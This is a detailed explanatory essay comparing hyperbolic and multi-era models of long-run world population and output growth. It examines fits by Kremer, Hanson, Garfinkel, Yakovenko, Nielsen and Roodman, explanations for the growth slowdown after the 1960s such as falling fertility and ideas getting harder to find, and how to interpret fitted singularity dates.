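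Korotayev also cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that could explain why milestones and population follow similar curves. Fomin found that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between successive turning points, and that the intervals between them shrank by about the same factor. The growth factor is plausible as an average, but by Kremer's figures population grew about sevenfold between the first cities and the age of Socrates and Buddha, and only about doubled between 500 and 1500.

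Different milestones can give a very different date. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* uses the main phases of technological change and puts the singularity in the early 22nd century. Such fits are also hard to refute. Korotayev's curve for Modis's list predicts about five new milestones between 1995 and 2026, each comparable to farming or the Industrial Revolution, but whether they occurred depends on who compiles the list.

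Korotayev interprets the late 2020s as an inflection point after which change slows down, not as an explosion. He thinks the slowdown began some decades earlier, as it did for population. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one because those years coincide with the evolutionary singularity. That coincidence can't support such a high probability, because Panov's method gives 2004 when applied to one of the two lists.

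## Does one accelerating curve fit history better than a few separate growth eras?

Many historians divide the past into foraging, farming and industrial eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate, separated by rapid transitions. On that view, growth sped up two or three times, and the singularity date predicted by fitting a single hyperbola has no particular meaning because no one growth process runs through the whole series.

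### Hanson's sum of eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) turned this view into a formula, which he revised in 2000. He fitted a sum of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from De Long's preferred series.

Such a sum grows at the average of its terms' growth rates, weighted by their size. A fast-growing term has little effect on the total while it is small, but it eventually overtakes the others, and the total then grows at that term's rate. Hanson thinks of each new term as a new sector inside the old economy.

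| Term | Years to double | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 |

The unnamed term has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson needed it because three terms fit visibly much worse. Growth rose too gradually around the Industrial Revolution for farming to give way to industry in one step. He therefore also tried a formula in which the speed of each transition can vary. For two terms x and y it is

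(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With a = 1 it is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero spreads it over centuries. Hanson's estimates of a were 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry. He suggests that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry complemented each other. In this version the three doubling times are 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and industry becomes the larger term only in 2020.

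Hanson gives an average error of 1.8% for the four-term sum, 1.7% for the CES version and 10% for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. These percentages probably refer to the logarithms of output, which he fitted. They can't refer to output itself, because a farming term that doubles every 860 years grows 2.2-fold per thousand years, while population, which accounted for most of the growth in output at the time, grew 3.4-fold in the thousand years before the year 1 and 1.6-fold in the thousand years after. The curve must therefore miss output by much more than 2% somewhere. The errors still rank the fits, but Hanson didn't correct for the number of adjustable constants, which is eight in each of the two best fits and two or three in a hyperbola.

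The two kinds of model are also closer relatives than they seem, because a simple hyperbola is itself a sum of exponentials:

1/(t_c − t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(t_c − t)) dλ

Each value of λ contributes a term that grows at the constant rate λ, and the faster terms start out smaller. Hanson's sum has four growth rates, while the hyperbola includes every positive rate. A few well-spaced terms can therefore follow a hyperbola for a long time, and the two are hard to distinguish with noisy data. Hanson's sum eventually settles at the growth rate of its fastest term and stays finite on every date, whereas the hyperbola becomes infinite on a particular date.

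In a comment on a later essay, Roodman objects that the sum, taken literally, requires the seeds of every revolution to have been present from the start. In the year 1, Hanson's industry term would have been worth far less than a billionth of a billionth of a cent. Roodman would prefer a model in which growth depends on the current state of the economy rather than on the date. Hanson does suggest that a new era might need an economy of some minimum size, or that a larger economy might have more chances of stumbling on one, but the formula he fitted includes neither idea.

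### An era after industry?

Hanson asked what a further era would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In the CES version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. If the next era brought a similar speedup, the doubling time would fall from industry's 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The four-term sum gives a wider range, from under three weeks to four years. Hanson imagined a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041. Within six years, output would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He mentions computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

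Hanson dates the transition to 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2067, 2075 or the 22nd century, depending on the model and on what the eras are assumed to have in common. The first three of those years had already passed when he wrote. As a check, he refitted both models to data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the arrival of industry in 2060. Hanson concluded that the models give growth rates more reliably than dates.

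The CES version has done worse since. Its constants imply that world output should now be growing by nearly 6% a year, and eventually by more than 11%. Actual growth is roughly 3%, or perhaps 4% with De Long's allowance for new goods. The four-term sum, which levels off at about 4.7%, comes closer. A model that divides history into eras can still predict too much acceleration.

Roodman adds in his comment that a run of ever faster eras also leads to a singularity. Suppose each era lasts nine doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before. An era with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks lasts nearly 21 weeks, the next about 23 hours and the one after that nine minutes. However many eras follow, they all end within the same 21 weeks, just as infinitely many shrinking doublings fit into a century on a hyperbola. Hanson had already called an infinite series of eras quite unreasonable to expect.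 He thought physical limits would intervene within a few decades, and argued only that one more era was plausible.

### Leaving out the industrial era

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online essay from September 2020, examines whether growth was already accelerating before industry. Modern data can't settle this, because growth rose around the Industrial Revolution whether or not it had been accelerating before. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2% a year. A regression like Kremer's would find a positive scale effect, B, in that series, even though the growth rate changed only once.

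He therefore fitted the equation

growth rate = a·P^B

to the standard population estimates (P) from 10,000 BCE, ending the series at later and later dates. B was not significantly above zero until the series reached about 1750. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, or exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of 1, but its upper end is only just below Roodman's 0.55. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, B was significantly positive for most end dates. This result depended on one observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and disappeared without it. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential curve also fitted better than a simple hyperbola.

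These estimates are mostly guesses, so Garfinkel also looked at reconstructions for single regions, such as China, that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a measure of population. He worked from the published graphs and ran no statistics of his own. Most of the reconstructions show a large burst of growth, which archaeologists often link to intensive farming, and many then level off or fall.

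Other radiocarbon evidence fits neither view well. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* finds that population grew by an average of 0.04% a year through most of the past 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew at the same rate as foraging societies of the time. These rates show no sign of a separate farming era, and the foragers' rate is more than 100 times that of Hanson's hunting term. In Europe, however, cemeteries and radiocarbon dates both suggest that growth sped up when farming arrived.

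Slow growth in the first millennium CE, which also departed from Kremer's rule, fits neither a smooth hyperbola nor a steady farming era. *The lost millennium* finds the slowdown in both McEvedy and Jones's figures and HYDE's. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, growth was about two-thirds slower than between 1000 and 200 BCE, even though population was larger than ever before. Garfinkel's favourite alternative to the hyperbola can accommodate this, since he suspects that growth within each era was messy, with a rough upper limit. But that theory allows almost any pattern below the limit, so the slowdown gives it little support.

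### The replies to Garfinkel

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on the essay, accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. Whether growth appears to speed up after the year 1 depends on the population estimate for that year. In Kremer's table, which uses 170 million, population grew 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that rate it would have grown 450-fold in the preceding 10,000 years, but in the table it grew only 42-fold, so growth sped up. With Biraben's estimate of 255 million for the year 1, the later rate would imply 30-fold growth over those 10,000 years, but the figures give 64-fold growth, so growth slowed down.

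Christiano thought that losing this evidence should make people less certain without moving them towards separate eras. Growth clearly rose over much longer spans, and it rose again after 1500, when the data improve. He argued that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly and need more constants than one accelerating curve. He also thought it was inconsistent to reject guesswork in population tables, as Garfinkel does, but take the three eras seriously because of historians' traditional accounts, which rest on the same kind of guesswork.

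Garfinkel replied that a worldwide transition could easily take several centuries as new methods spread from country to country, so a gradual rise after 1500 is compatible with one. The one-time arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised population in that period. His main reason for favouring a transition is qualitative. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, which limited how much anyone could make or move. The change also began in Britain, when China had roughly 30 times as many people but made little technical progress.

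The British example counts against a simple link between a country's population and its inventions, but Kremer's model concerns the world as a whole. Christiano answered that a model with random shocks can be wrong by 500 years or more about the date of an industrial revolution. With errors that large, whether Britain or China industrialized first hardly affects how well the model fits.

Anton Howes, a historian of invention, pointed out that each new technology gives a limited boost. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain the most, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has a tractor. When many such boosts come close together, total output rises smoothly, and when they are far apart, it seems to stagnate. The same history can therefore look like a series of steps in one industry and a curve in the world total, which helps explain why the argument is so hard to settle.

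### Yakovenko's two curves and a peak

Yakovenko found accelerating growth on both sides of a single break. He used population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, taken from HYDE up to 1799 and from Gapminder, the United Nations and the World Bank after that. His equation adds exponential growth to Kremer's hyperbolic growth:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

While population N is small, the first term is the larger one and growth is almost exponential. The terms are equal when N reaches C/T, and beyond that point growth becomes increasingly hyperbolic. The solution is

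N = (C/T)/(e^((t_s − t)/T) − 1)

where t_s is the singularity date.

One such curve, with T at 2,800 years, covers the period from 10,000 BCE to 1700. Until about 3000 BCE it is nearly exponential, with population growing 2.7-fold every 2,800 years. (The abstract gives T as 2,080 years, and Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* repeats that figure, but only 2,800 reproduces the fitted curve.) This first curve reaches its singularity in 3130, and if population had stayed on it, there would now be about 800 million people. Instead, a second curve, with T at 593 years, takes over in 1693. It soon becomes a simple hyperbola, which fits well until 2000 and reaches its singularity in 2030, 1,100 years earlier than the first curve.

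Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. But a straight-line relation between two rising quantities is weak evidence of cause. The date 1693 is also early for this explanation because, as Garfinkel points out, coal did not matter much until the 19th century.

To avoid an infinite population, Yakovenko replaced the straight line for 1/N with

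1/N = √((t_s − t)² + τ²)/C

Long before 2030 this is almost the same as the hyperbola. Near 2030 the τ² keeps the right-hand side above zero, so population reaches a maximum of C/τ, which is 8.23 billion when τ is 32 years. Population then falls as it rose, reaching 5.8 billion in 2062, the same as the curve gives for 1998. That symmetry comes from squaring t_s − t and not from data, since there are none from after the peak. In a more general version of the equation, population eventually settles at 443 million, fewer than were alive in 1700.

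The peak already looks doubtful. World population has reached 8.3 billion, above the predicted maximum, and is growing by 0.83% a year, compared with about 0.4% on the curve. Yakovenko did say that the peak might come a decade or two late, and that this delay would be minuscule on the scale of human history.

### Nielsen's straight lines

Nielsen also found accelerating growth, but no break at the Industrial Revolution. He fitted three separate simple hyperbolas to population tables from Scott Manning and the US Census Bureau. The second column of the table gives the number of percentage points that each billion people adds to the annual growth rate.

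| Period | Growth per billion people | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 2.21 | 104 BCE |
| 500–1200 | 0.34 | 2013 |
| 1400–1950 | 0.45 | 2037 |

Nielsen calls this growth remarkably stable because the three periods cover about 89% of the past 12,000 years. But the effect of population on growth falls to less than a sixth of its earlier value between the first period and the second. The growth rate drops from 0.25% a year in 500 BCE to less than 0.07% a thousand years later, and population in the year 1 is 71% above a curve fitted to the later data. Nielsen therefore also divides history into separate eras, using hyperbolas where Hanson uses exponentials. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) extends the analysis to two million years and requires another break, between 46,000 and 27,000 BCE.

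Nielsen's explanation of the hyperbola has a flaw. He assumes that the drive to have children is constant per person, which alone would produce exponential growth. He gets a hyperbola by making the percentage growth rate, instead of the number of births, proportional to everyone's combined drive.

His case against an industrial takeoff rests on the straight lines in his plots of 1/N. He argues that it makes no sense to divide such a line into slow and fast parts with different causes. This is true of a perfectly straight line, but a plot of reciprocals squeezes the modern period into a narrow strip at the bottom, where large departures from it are hard to see.

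A plot of 1/GWP could hide an industrial takeoff that is present in the data. Nielsen's *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits a straight line to 1/GWP from 1000 to 1955 and concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the trajectory. With the constants he published in 2017, that line gives output of $1.75 trillion in 1913, compared with about $2.7 trillion in Roodman's series. Output grew by 2.1% a year between 1870 and 1913, while the line implies 1.2%. Yet on a graph that begins in 1000, the gap in 1913 takes up only about 2% of the height.

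Taking reciprocals also exaggerates errors in the older figures. A 10% error in the population of 1400 moves its point between four and five times as far as a 10% error for 1900. This helps explain why Nielsen and Yakovenko disagree about a break around 1700, since whether there was one depends largely on the population in 1400, half a century after the Black Death. Nielsen's curve rises from 350 million people in 1400 to roughly 650 million in 1693, while Yakovenko's rises from about 456 million to roughly 580 million. These are growth rates of about 0.2% and 0.08% a year, and only the slower rate makes the later growth look like a sudden change.

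### What the data can distinguish

The data are good enough to reject the simplest version of each view. One smooth hyperbola can't describe the past 12,000 years, because growth was slow in the first millennium CE and Nielsen himself uses three curves. Three steady eras with abrupt switches also fail, because growth rose over several centuries after 1500. A hyperbola with large, long-lasting shocks and a few eras with gradual transitions both remain plausible, and they can produce almost the same series.

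A fair comparison would fit both models to the same data, specify how the errors behave, and penalize extra constants. In his comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman stressed specifying the errors, because any curve fits perfectly if an undefined error term can absorb the gaps between the curve and the data. Christiano expected Roodman's model to fit China's population figures better than a series of exponentials would, but he did not report testing this. Even if one model clearly fit better, that result would need to hold up when the figure for the year 1 is changed.

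The choice matters because the two views imply different things about growth after a slowdown. If the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, a slow century is an interruption, and growth should normally accelerate again as the economy gets larger. If history contains only two or three transitions, growth has no such tendency between them, and a forecast depends on whether another transition is coming, which is hard to judge from so few past cases. Garfinkel thinks that simple extrapolation from two jumps would still put the chance of at least one more above 50%, though below what a hyperbola implies. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly argues that a future growth explosion is plausible on either view, but that the case for it is somewhat weaker if it relies on separate eras.

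## Why did population and output fall below the curve after the 1960s?

World population and GWP both grew faster in the 1960s than in any decade before or since. To stay on a hyperbola, both growth rates had to keep rising, but they fell. Population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s, or a few years earlier in some series, and has since fallen to 0.83%. Output growth has fallen less, but the fitted curves predicted that it would rise steeply.

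### Fewer births

The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts world fertility at 5 births per woman in 1950 and 2.24 now. A population needs about 2.1 to hold steady in the long run, and slightly more where many girls die young. According to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, more than two-thirds of people live in countries below that level. Population still grows mainly because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having children.

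The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central projection rises from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Yakovenko's symmetrical curve peaked at 8.23 billion. In September 2026 the United Nations still listed the 2024 edition as its latest.

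World population may peak much sooner than the UN projects. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The IMF article puts the fall below 2.1 at around 2050. The estimates of current fertility differ less than those dates suggest, since 2.24 is already close to replacement, but the difference matters a good deal for the date of the peak. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper puts the peak in 2056, about three decades before the UN does, according to Aris (2026), *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

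### Output slowed for a different reason at first

GWP growth roughly equals population growth plus growth in income per person. The table splits Roodman's GWP figures into these two parts, using UN population estimates. The last column shows how fast income per person would have had to grow, given actual population growth, for GWP to grow at the rate his preferred fit implies.

| Period | GWP growth | Population growth | Income per person, actual | Income per person, required by the fit |
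|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Between the 1960s and the 1970s, GWP growth fell by 1.2 percentage points, nearly all of it because income per person grew more slowly. The end of the post-war boom, in which Western Europe and Japan had been catching up with the United States, and the oil shocks explain the slowdown better than falling birth rates do. Lower birth rates can't have caused it by reducing the number of inventors, because a child not born in 1968 would have been only 12 in 1980.

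Slower population growth matters more over the longer period, accounting for 0.8 of the 1.4 percentage points by which GWP growth fell between the 1960s and the 2010s. It also meant that income per person had to grow faster to keep output on the curve. By the 2010s, income per person would have had to grow by nearly 5% a year, about twice as fast as it did.

Davidson noted that income per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) puts the American rate at about 2% a year. The world average can grow faster when poorer countries adopt existing technology, as China and India did after 2000. So the acceleration in world output between 1870 and the 1960s came largely from faster population growth and from other countries catching up, and neither can speed up forever.

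### The step from output to people

In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology and raise output, and higher output supports more people. The demographic transition broke the last step. Typically, death rates fall first and birth rates follow, so population growth rises and then declines.

In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) trace how the split of output growth between population and income per person changed in Western Europe. Output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% between 1700 and 1820, and in both periods population growth absorbed about two-thirds of the increase. Population grew only 40% as fast as output between 1820 and 1870, and 20% as fast between 1929 and 1990, so most of the gain went into higher incomes.

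Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, almost a century before world population growth did. The world total kept accelerating because death rates were falling in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where birth rates were still high. World population therefore stayed near a hyperbola for decades after the richest countries had stopped following one, and a fit to the world total in 1960 could not have revealed that change.

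### Why richer parents had fewer children

Galor and Weil argue that faster technological change led parents to have fewer children. Many economists had instead credited higher incomes. Children can learn farming methods that stay the same for generations by watching their parents, so school adds little. But when methods change quickly, their parents' knowledge goes out of date and the ability to judge new techniques becomes valuable. Parents then have reason to pay for schooling, and to have fewer children so that they can afford it.

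In the model, each adult divides their time between work and raising children. They must first earn enough to subsist. In a poor society this takes up most of their time, so a rise in wages leaves more for children and population grows faster, as Malthus expected. Once wages are well above subsistence, the share of time that goes to children settles at a constant, γ. If a child takes a fraction τ of a parent's time to raise and schooling takes a further fraction e, the number of children per adult is

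n = γ/(τ + e)

Higher wages no longer change n, the number of children per adult, but more schooling lowers it. Suppose adults spend 30% of their time raising children (γ = 0.3) and an unschooled child takes 15% of a parent's time. Each adult then has two children, and since every child in the model has only one parent, the population doubles each generation. If schooling takes another 15% per child, each adult has one child and the population stops growing.

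Galor and Weil also assume that technology improves faster in a larger population. For thousands of years, technology changes too slowly to make schooling worthwhile. When the population becomes large enough, parents begin to educate their children, educated children speed up technological change, and faster change makes education even more valuable. Population growth rises at first, because families can afford more children, and later falls, because parents invest more in each child. The effect of population on technology that produces hyperbolic growth therefore eventually ends it. Korotayev's literacy equation gives a similar result by assuming that literacy lowers births, whereas Galor and Weil derive the fall from parents' choices.

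English history fits this account reasonably well. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–1856 and 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. Annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the 20th century. Falling mortality explains the timing less well, because English life expectancy rose from 33 to 40 years between the 1740s and the 1840s, decades before fertility fell. But schooling, city life and women's wages all changed at much the same time, so their effects can't be separated using one country's history.

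Later cases also count against income as the main cause of falling fertility. The Indian state of Kerala had a fertility rate of about 1.8 in 1991, when its people were still fairly poor but widely educated. Saudi Arabia, which was far richer, averaged about 5.8 between 1980 and 2000. This roughly fits Galor and Weil's theory, because oil had raised Saudi incomes without requiring most parents to school their children for new kinds of work.

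Rising skills explain the most recent declines in fertility less well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that most of the fall has taken place outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They fitted a model to 236 countries, with a common component and a separate trend for each country. The common component peaked in 1978. The separate trends now drive fertility down, and 219 of them are negative and none is levelling off. They conclude that none of the usual explanations can account for this, and conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. The finding doesn't refute Galor and Weil, because less educated women may still be having fewer children in order to school them better, but it does suggest that fertility can now fall even when rising skills contribute little.

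Charles Jones simulated the whole sequence in his 2001 article *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* In his model, higher wages raise fertility when people are poor and lower it when they are rich, because time spent on children then costs more in lost earnings. The simulation reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat incomes, followed by a sharp rise within two centuries. Population and ideas reinforce each other throughout, as in Kremer's model. But Jones found that the most important factor in the move to modern growth was arguably a rise in the share of output paid to inventors, through property rights and similar institutions. No direct record of that share exists for most of history, so ranking it first depends heavily on the model. If the ranking is right, the acceleration depended on more than population size, and a larger population with poor rewards for invention might have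 gained little from its size.

### Did the world run out of room?

Ecologists have offered a different reason for the slowdown. In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) compared the yearly population growth rate with population size from 1800 to 2023. Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, was a co-author. From 1800 to 1949, the growth rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points per additional billion people, which is close to Kremer's figure of 0.52 and describes nearly the same hyperbola. After an unsettled decade, the relationship reversed, and from 1962 onwards the growth rate fell by about 0.24 points per additional billion.

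If that decline continued in a straight line, growth would reach zero at 11.7 to 12.4 billion people. Bradshaw and colleagues date this to between 2067 and 2076, but those dates don't follow from their equation. Their equation gives a logistic curve, which approaches its ceiling more and more slowly. With their constants, population would be only about 10.6 billion in 2070.

The fit after 1962 has an R² of 0.95. But population has grown by a fairly similar number of people every year since then, so it has risen almost steadily with time. Any steady decline over those sixty years would therefore give a high R² against population size, whether the cause was crowding, contraception or schools. In a published comment, Phillip Haubrock objected that the demographic transition could explain the decline. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) answer in *Reply to comment* that the transition is a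 description with no single cause and doesn't predict a straight line. They add that crowding might itself affect people's choices, for instance by making children more expensive. They take the Kerala and Gulf comparison as evidence that no simple economic law governs fertility.

All of this is possible, but it makes crowding hard to tell apart from the other explanations. The paper's evidence mostly favours the others. Life expectancy rose throughout the decline, whereas shortages of food or water should have raised deaths. By the paper's own measure, humanity began to use more than the Earth regenerates in 1970, eight years after growth began to decline, so this overuse can't have started the decline. Growth also began to decline first in higher-income regions and last in sub-Saharan Africa, in about 2010, as one would expect if development lowers fertility. Bradshaw and colleagues point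 to development based on fossil fuels as the main driver.

Their estimate that the Earth can sustain only about 2.5 billion people does little to explain the slowdown. They define it as the population at which growth was fastest before 1950, but they date that maximum to 1929–1930, when there were only a little over 2 billion people. Fast growth at a given population size is also poor evidence that the size is sustainable. They also calculate from estimates of resource use that 2.35 billion people could live at today's average consumption on half of what the Earth regenerates. They acknowledge that this figure depends on how much one chooses to leave unused.

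### Why income could not take the place of people

Output could have stayed on a hyperbola even without a population explosion if income per person had accelerated enough. Richer societies put far more effort into research, but Bloom and colleagues estimated that American research effort had grown about 23-fold since the 1930s while technology advanced no faster.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, accommodates both facts with the general research equation that Kremer had also used, written in different letters:

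(dA/dt)/A = α·N^λ·A^(−β)

Here N is the number of people producing ideas, λ is Kremer's ψ, and β is 1 − φ, so a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. For technology to grow at a constant rate, N^λ must rise as fast as A^β. With λ at 1 and β at 3, as Jones takes from Bloom and colleagues, research effort must grow three times as fast as technology. A 23-fold increase in research effort over about seven decades is a little over 4% a year, enough for technology to grow by about 1.4% a year, which is close to what happened. For technology to grow twice as fast, research effort would have had to double roughly every eight years, and a hyperbola would have required even faster growth later on.

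Higher incomes can't keep increasing the number of researchers. In a Malthusian economy, income per person stayed near subsistence, so doubling output doubled the population and with it the number of potential inventors. In a modern economy, doubling income per person doubles what a country can spend on research but also roughly doubles researchers' pay. The country can afford about as many researchers as before, unless something other than people can do the work.

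A country can still move a larger share of its people into research and give them more schooling, but only up to a limit. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights Jones's estimate that such temporary sources supplied about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s, and that population growth supplied the other 0.3. The temporary sources include more education, a larger share of people in work, a larger share of workers in research, and better use of talent that discrimination had wasted. On this account, growth stayed steady at 2% a year partly by luck, because several temporary gains offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Growth should therefore slow as those gains run out, although untapped talent in China, India and elsewhere could postpone this for a long time.

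### Was the singularity cancelled in 1960?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularized the broken-loop explanation in an April 2019 essay, *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. He began with the doomsday equation and attributed its shrinking doubling times to the same loop between people and technology. The doubling times stopped shrinking around 1960 because people had begun to use higher incomes for things other than larger families. Without a growing supply of people, the economy lost the input that had made its growth accelerate.

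This account of the mechanism holds up well and agrees with Davidson's later explanation, but the date is less exact than the title suggests. Western Europe had left the loop by the 1870s, world population growth peaked in the 1960s, and GWP growth stayed above Roodman's fitted curve until about 1980. Output doubles in about 14 years at the growth rate of the 1960s and in about 20 years at that of the 2010s. The loss of the loop is a better explanation for why growth didn't rise after 1980 than for why it fell in the 1970s.

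Growth had to fall below the hyperbola before the singularity, since families could hardly have kept doubling in size. "Cancelled" may therefore wrongly suggest that infinite growth was otherwise on its way. The loop ended through smaller families rather than the famine that Malthus would have predicted, so growth slowed while people were getting richer and living longer.

### What a shrinking population would do

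Kremer assumed that technology's growth rate is proportional to population, (dA/dt)/A = αN. Growth is then hyperbolic if better technology raises N, and technology grows exponentially if N is constant. Jones worked out the case in which N shrinks by a fixed percentage η every year.

The growth rate of technology then shrinks by the same percentage, so each year adds less than the one before. The additions sum to a finite total, and income per person levels off at

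y* = y₀·e^(g/η)

where y₀ is income today and g is its current growth rate. If incomes now grow by 1% a year and population falls by 1% a year, income ends up at e, or about 2.7, times its present level. If ideas also get harder to find at the rates Bloom and colleagues estimated, it ends up only 60% to 90% higher. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

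The result requires population to keep shrinking. Even a small population of constant size keeps adding ideas, so in the same model its living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly if ideas get harder to find. Jones also let parents choose how many children to have, and found that even a government that wanted the best outcome for society could get stuck with a shrinking population if it waited too long to act.

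But population might not shrink indefinitely. Jones notes that groups with large families could make up a growing share of the population, and mentions Israel's ultraorthodox community, where fertility has been above seven births per woman in recent decades. Kortum (2022) responded to the paper in slides titled *The End of Economic Growth*. He doubted that the outcome would be so bad, and wasn't sure he would mind if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times richer than we are.

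This is unlikely to affect growth much for several decades. In the UN's central projection, the world has about 2 billion more people in 2100 than today, and population has only just begun to decline. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right about 2056, the decline could begin while people now in school are still working.

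## Do the fitted singularities tell us anything about future growth?

Infinite output is impossible, so a fitted singularity date can't be a literal forecast. We may still learn something from the fit about the years before that date, and people have interpreted it in four ways. The fit may be obsolete, because the process behind it stopped when richer people began to have fewer children. It may be a sign that one kind of growth is about to be replaced by another. It may show that the world economy is unstable and prone to both booms and collapses. Or it may show what would happen if rising output could once again produce more inventors, perhaps machines.

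Roodman mainly argues for instability, and his case starts from a weakness in the standard theory of steady growth.

### Where steady growth comes from

Robert Solow's 1950s growth model assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy, and output grows steadily as a result. If that rate is 1% a year and capital earns a third of all income, income per person eventually grows by 1.5% a year. Roodman compares technology in this model to an anchor that drags along the seabed and limits the ship's speed. Solow's assumption matched the record of the industrial countries and avoided models in which output passes, as he put it, "any stated bound before Christmas".

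Over thousands of years, however, every input depends on output. Richer societies can spend more on research, machines, schooling and keeping children alive. Suppose that doubling labour, capital and skills together doubles output, and that society builds all three from fixed shares of output. Each can then grow steadily only at the same rate as output. Writing g_Y for the growth rate of output and g_A for that of technology,

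g_Y = g_A + g_Y

which is possible only if technology doesn't grow at all. Any society that keeps improving its technology will therefore see growth speed up.

Fixed land changes this very little. If land's share of output is a tenth, the equation becomes g_Y = g_A + 0.9·g_Y, so output must grow ten times as fast as technology. For technology to grow steadily too, g_Y must equal (1 − φ)·g_A, where φ is zero if a dollar of research always buys the same improvement and negative if each advance makes the next more expensive. Both conditions hold only if φ is exactly −9. Roodman's estimate of φ from recent American data is about −3, which is already pessimistic about research.

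This shows that steady growth needs an explanation, and the demographic transition offers one. Since that transition, higher output has not led to more people, so labour, a major input, grows independently of output. With Roodman's own shares for the inputs and φ at −3, population growth of 1% a year gives steady output growth of 2%. Solow's assumption that labour grows at a fixed rate is reasonable for the 20th century, though wrong for the Middle Ages.

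### When explosion turns into collapse

Roodman names three things his model leaves out that would matter more as growth sped up. The first is the time innovations take to spread. The second is people's ability to choose how much to invest. In the model, they invest the same share of output in each input whether the economy grows by 1% or 100% a year. The third is physical limits. Production ultimately depends on energy from the sun and the Earth's interior, but in the usual equations it can continue without using anything up.

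To see what limits might do, he added a stock of natural resources, R, to the simulated economy that exploded around 1800:

dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

Resources renew at 0.1% a year, and production uses them up in proportion to output, Y. The stock of resources grows as long as output is less than a tenth of it. In the simulation, this slow growth in the stock makes the take-off come about 1,000 years earlier. Output then passes the threshold, and the stock starts to shrink.

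Output shows little sign of the coming collapse, because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 in the production equation. If nothing else changed, losing 90% of them would reduce output by about a fifth, and growth in the other inputs easily makes up for that. Production therefore keeps rising and uses up the remaining resources faster. When they are nearly gone, output falls to zero.

The simulation shows that an accelerating economy need not end in infinite output, so the infinity in simpler versions is not a good reason to reject every model of this kind. The simulation is much weaker as a warning, because its two constants are illustrative and nobody in it uses less of a resource as it becomes scarce, which is why Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic.

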